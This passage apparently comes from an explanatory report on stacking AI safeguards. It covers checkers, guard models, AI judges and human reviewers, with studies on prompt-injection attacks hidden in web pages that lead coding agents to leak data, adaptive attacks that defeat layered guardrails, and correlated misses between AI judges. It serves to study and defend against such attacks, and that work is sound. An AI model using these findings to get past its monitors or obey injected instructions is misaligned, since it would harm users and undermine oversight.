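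Checking some answers as well as the requests helped only slightly in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which used the same scoring system, Jev, for both checks. The answer check reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 out of 720. But only 7 of the 13 answers it blocked were harmful, and the number of safe prompts blocked apparently rose from 4 to 10 out of 250.

Layers may help even less against an attacker who adapts to them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put up to seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and ran attack software that adjusted to each arrangement. None of the four pairs they tested worked better than the stronger safeguard in the pair alone. Six weaker safeguards together let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and the 47% expected from testing each one separately.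 Adding the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model, cut the success rate to 2%, but the rate with that model alone was 3%.

### When the model matters more than the checker

Attackers can hide instructions in web pages that an agent reads. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested how often such instructions led coding agents to do something harmful, such as leak private data. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with and without a checker.

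| Model and program | Attacks that succeeded, no checker | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The checker in Codex cut successful attacks by about 70%, but GPT-5.6 Sol with a checker was still far more vulnerable than the Claude models without one. An organisation that compared only checkers would have missed this larger difference between models.

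Claude Code's checker had almost nothing to stop, since 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The zero is therefore little evidence of how good the checker is, and it applies only to this set of attacks. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, works 80% of the time.

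The comparison has other weaknesses. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its checker. The models also ran in different programs, which may explain part of the gap.

A strict enough safeguard can make up for a model that is more vulnerable to attack. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), a software firewall converted free text into a fixed message format, which left little room for persuasion. On travel planning tasks, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 fell from 55.32% to 3.26%, below the 4.35% for Claude Sonnet 4 without the firewall. The shop can't make customers write in a fixed format, but it could require one for messages from a supplier's ordering system.

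The same guardrails can also make one model safer and another less safe. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulated attacks on AI operators in a control room. Turning on a full set of guardrails reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini by 11 to 17 percentage points, but increased them on Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 10. One suggested reason is that the guardrails recognised only structured output, such as requests for action, and Claude Haiku wrote more of its harmful output as ordinary prose. This could explain why the guardrails didn't protect Claude Haiku, but not why more attacks succeeded with them on.

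### The cost in false alarms

If any one of several checks can stop a case, their false alarms accumulate. Three independent checks that each wrongly stop 2% of good cases together stop 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Of the shop's 950 good refunds a month, three checks would hold up about 56, while one would hold up 19.

The checks together stop fewer good refunds when their errors overlap. If all three stopped the same good refunds, the combined rate would still be 2%. In the example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time, the correlation lowers the share of cases in which at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.33%. Checks with very different errors therefore catch more bad cases together, but also stop more good ones.

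Combined safeguards can refuse more harmless requests than their separate refusal rates would lead you to expect. Alotaibi and Ahmed's model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests on its own and 83 with all seven safeguards. For 23 of those 83, no safeguard caused a refusal when tested alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so combining them can produce refusals that none of them would cause separately. The test deliberately used harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so ordinary customers would run into fewer refusals.

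The shop could instead block a refund only when two checks agree, but more bad refunds would then get through. The same happens with the two stages of Claude Code's classifier.

### How one layer can weaken another

People may relax when they know something else has already checked the work. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others checked boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were complete until the last part of the experiment, when the robot missed five defects.

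Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Having the robot go first roughly doubled the human miss rate, from 16% to 34%. The robot missed about 5% of defects. If people had still missed 16% of those, 0.8% of all defects would have got past both. The actual figure was about 1.8%, which was still much better than the robot alone.

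Both groups examined nearly all of each board and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues think the students working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention. If so, a manager who tracked only how long employees spent on each refund might not notice the problem. Some people do notice their own attention slipping. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, one user of AI agents said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

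A good filter also makes errors rarer among the cases a person reviews. The shop's guardrail lets through 941 refunds, 10 of them bad, so bad refunds fall from 5% to about 1% of those the employee sees. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites earlier research showing that people are more likely to miss things they rarely find, such as weapons in luggage.

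A second check may work better if the reviewer can't see the first verdict. In Cymek's experiments with pairs of human inspectors, those who saw their partner's marks spent less time searching than the partner had. Those who saw no marks showed no sign of trying less hard. Pairs found more targets than single inspectors whether or not the marks were visible, so the second inspection was useful even when the second inspector spent less time searching.

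A filter can also refer too many cases to people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, and argues that the second can lead to worse results because routine cases use up the reviewer's attention. The argument is based on modelling, but it fits the fall in the testers' catch rate as the number of prompts grew.

### What makes layers different enough

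*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct test of multiplication. It tested several checks on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were general AI models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Predicted to get past both | Actually got past both |
|---|---|---|
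| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The fixed rules and the AI judge missed different actions, so multiplying their separate miss rates gave nearly the correct combined rate. Two AI judges often missed the same actions, and choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. A second AI judge is therefore likely to help a shop much less than its accuracy on a separate test suggests.

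However, fixed rules have to cover the right cases. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions involving cloud services, which they weren't designed for. Adding rules for cloud services cut their overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three AI judges together had missed. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and the judges shared more of their misses.

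Referring a bad action to a person prevents it only if that person stops it. One judge in the study referred 47 of the 560 bad actions for human review. The judge's miss rate would be 1.4% if the reviewer stopped all of them and 9.8% if the reviewer stopped none. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would leave it at about 8.7%.

Yang's study had no human reviewer. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, compared a human check with written rules in the prompt for an AI system that rewrites CVs. Without either, 97% of the CVs contained at least one unsupported claim. The prompt rules reduced this to 50%, and human correction reduced it to 75%. Takano argues that the two safeguards complement each other, because the reviewer removed every invented name and was better at catching skills that the job advert asked for but the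 candidate lacked. But the prompt rules left no invented names either, and the difference on skills was one case against three out of 57. Takano was the only reviewer and didn't test the two safeguards together.

Giving the checks different information is another way to make their errors differ, as auto mode does with its scan of incoming text and its action classifier. Anthropic argues that the two checks add to each other's protection, because an attack has to get past the scan and also lead to an action that looks authorised to a classifier it can't address directly. This is a good reason to expect the checks to miss different attacks, but Trajectory Labs tested them together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

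Withholding information that a check needs makes it less accurate. SAFESHIELD's output check normally compares an answer with the passages the model used. When Zhou and colleagues withheld those passages, the check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%.

Even different checks can fail together if they depend on the same faulty source. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that a small common cause of failure can outweigh all the independent ones. Suppose three checks each miss 1% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, one bad case in a million gets past all three. If a shared fault also disables all three at once in one bad case in 1,000, about 1,000 times as many get through.

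If the stored returns policy left out the holiday extension, the representative, a checker using the same policy and an employee who relied on it would all wrongly refuse the refund for the coat. The shop can look for faults like this by sending test requests through the whole system and comparing the results with answers from someone who knows the rules and doesn't consult the stored policy.
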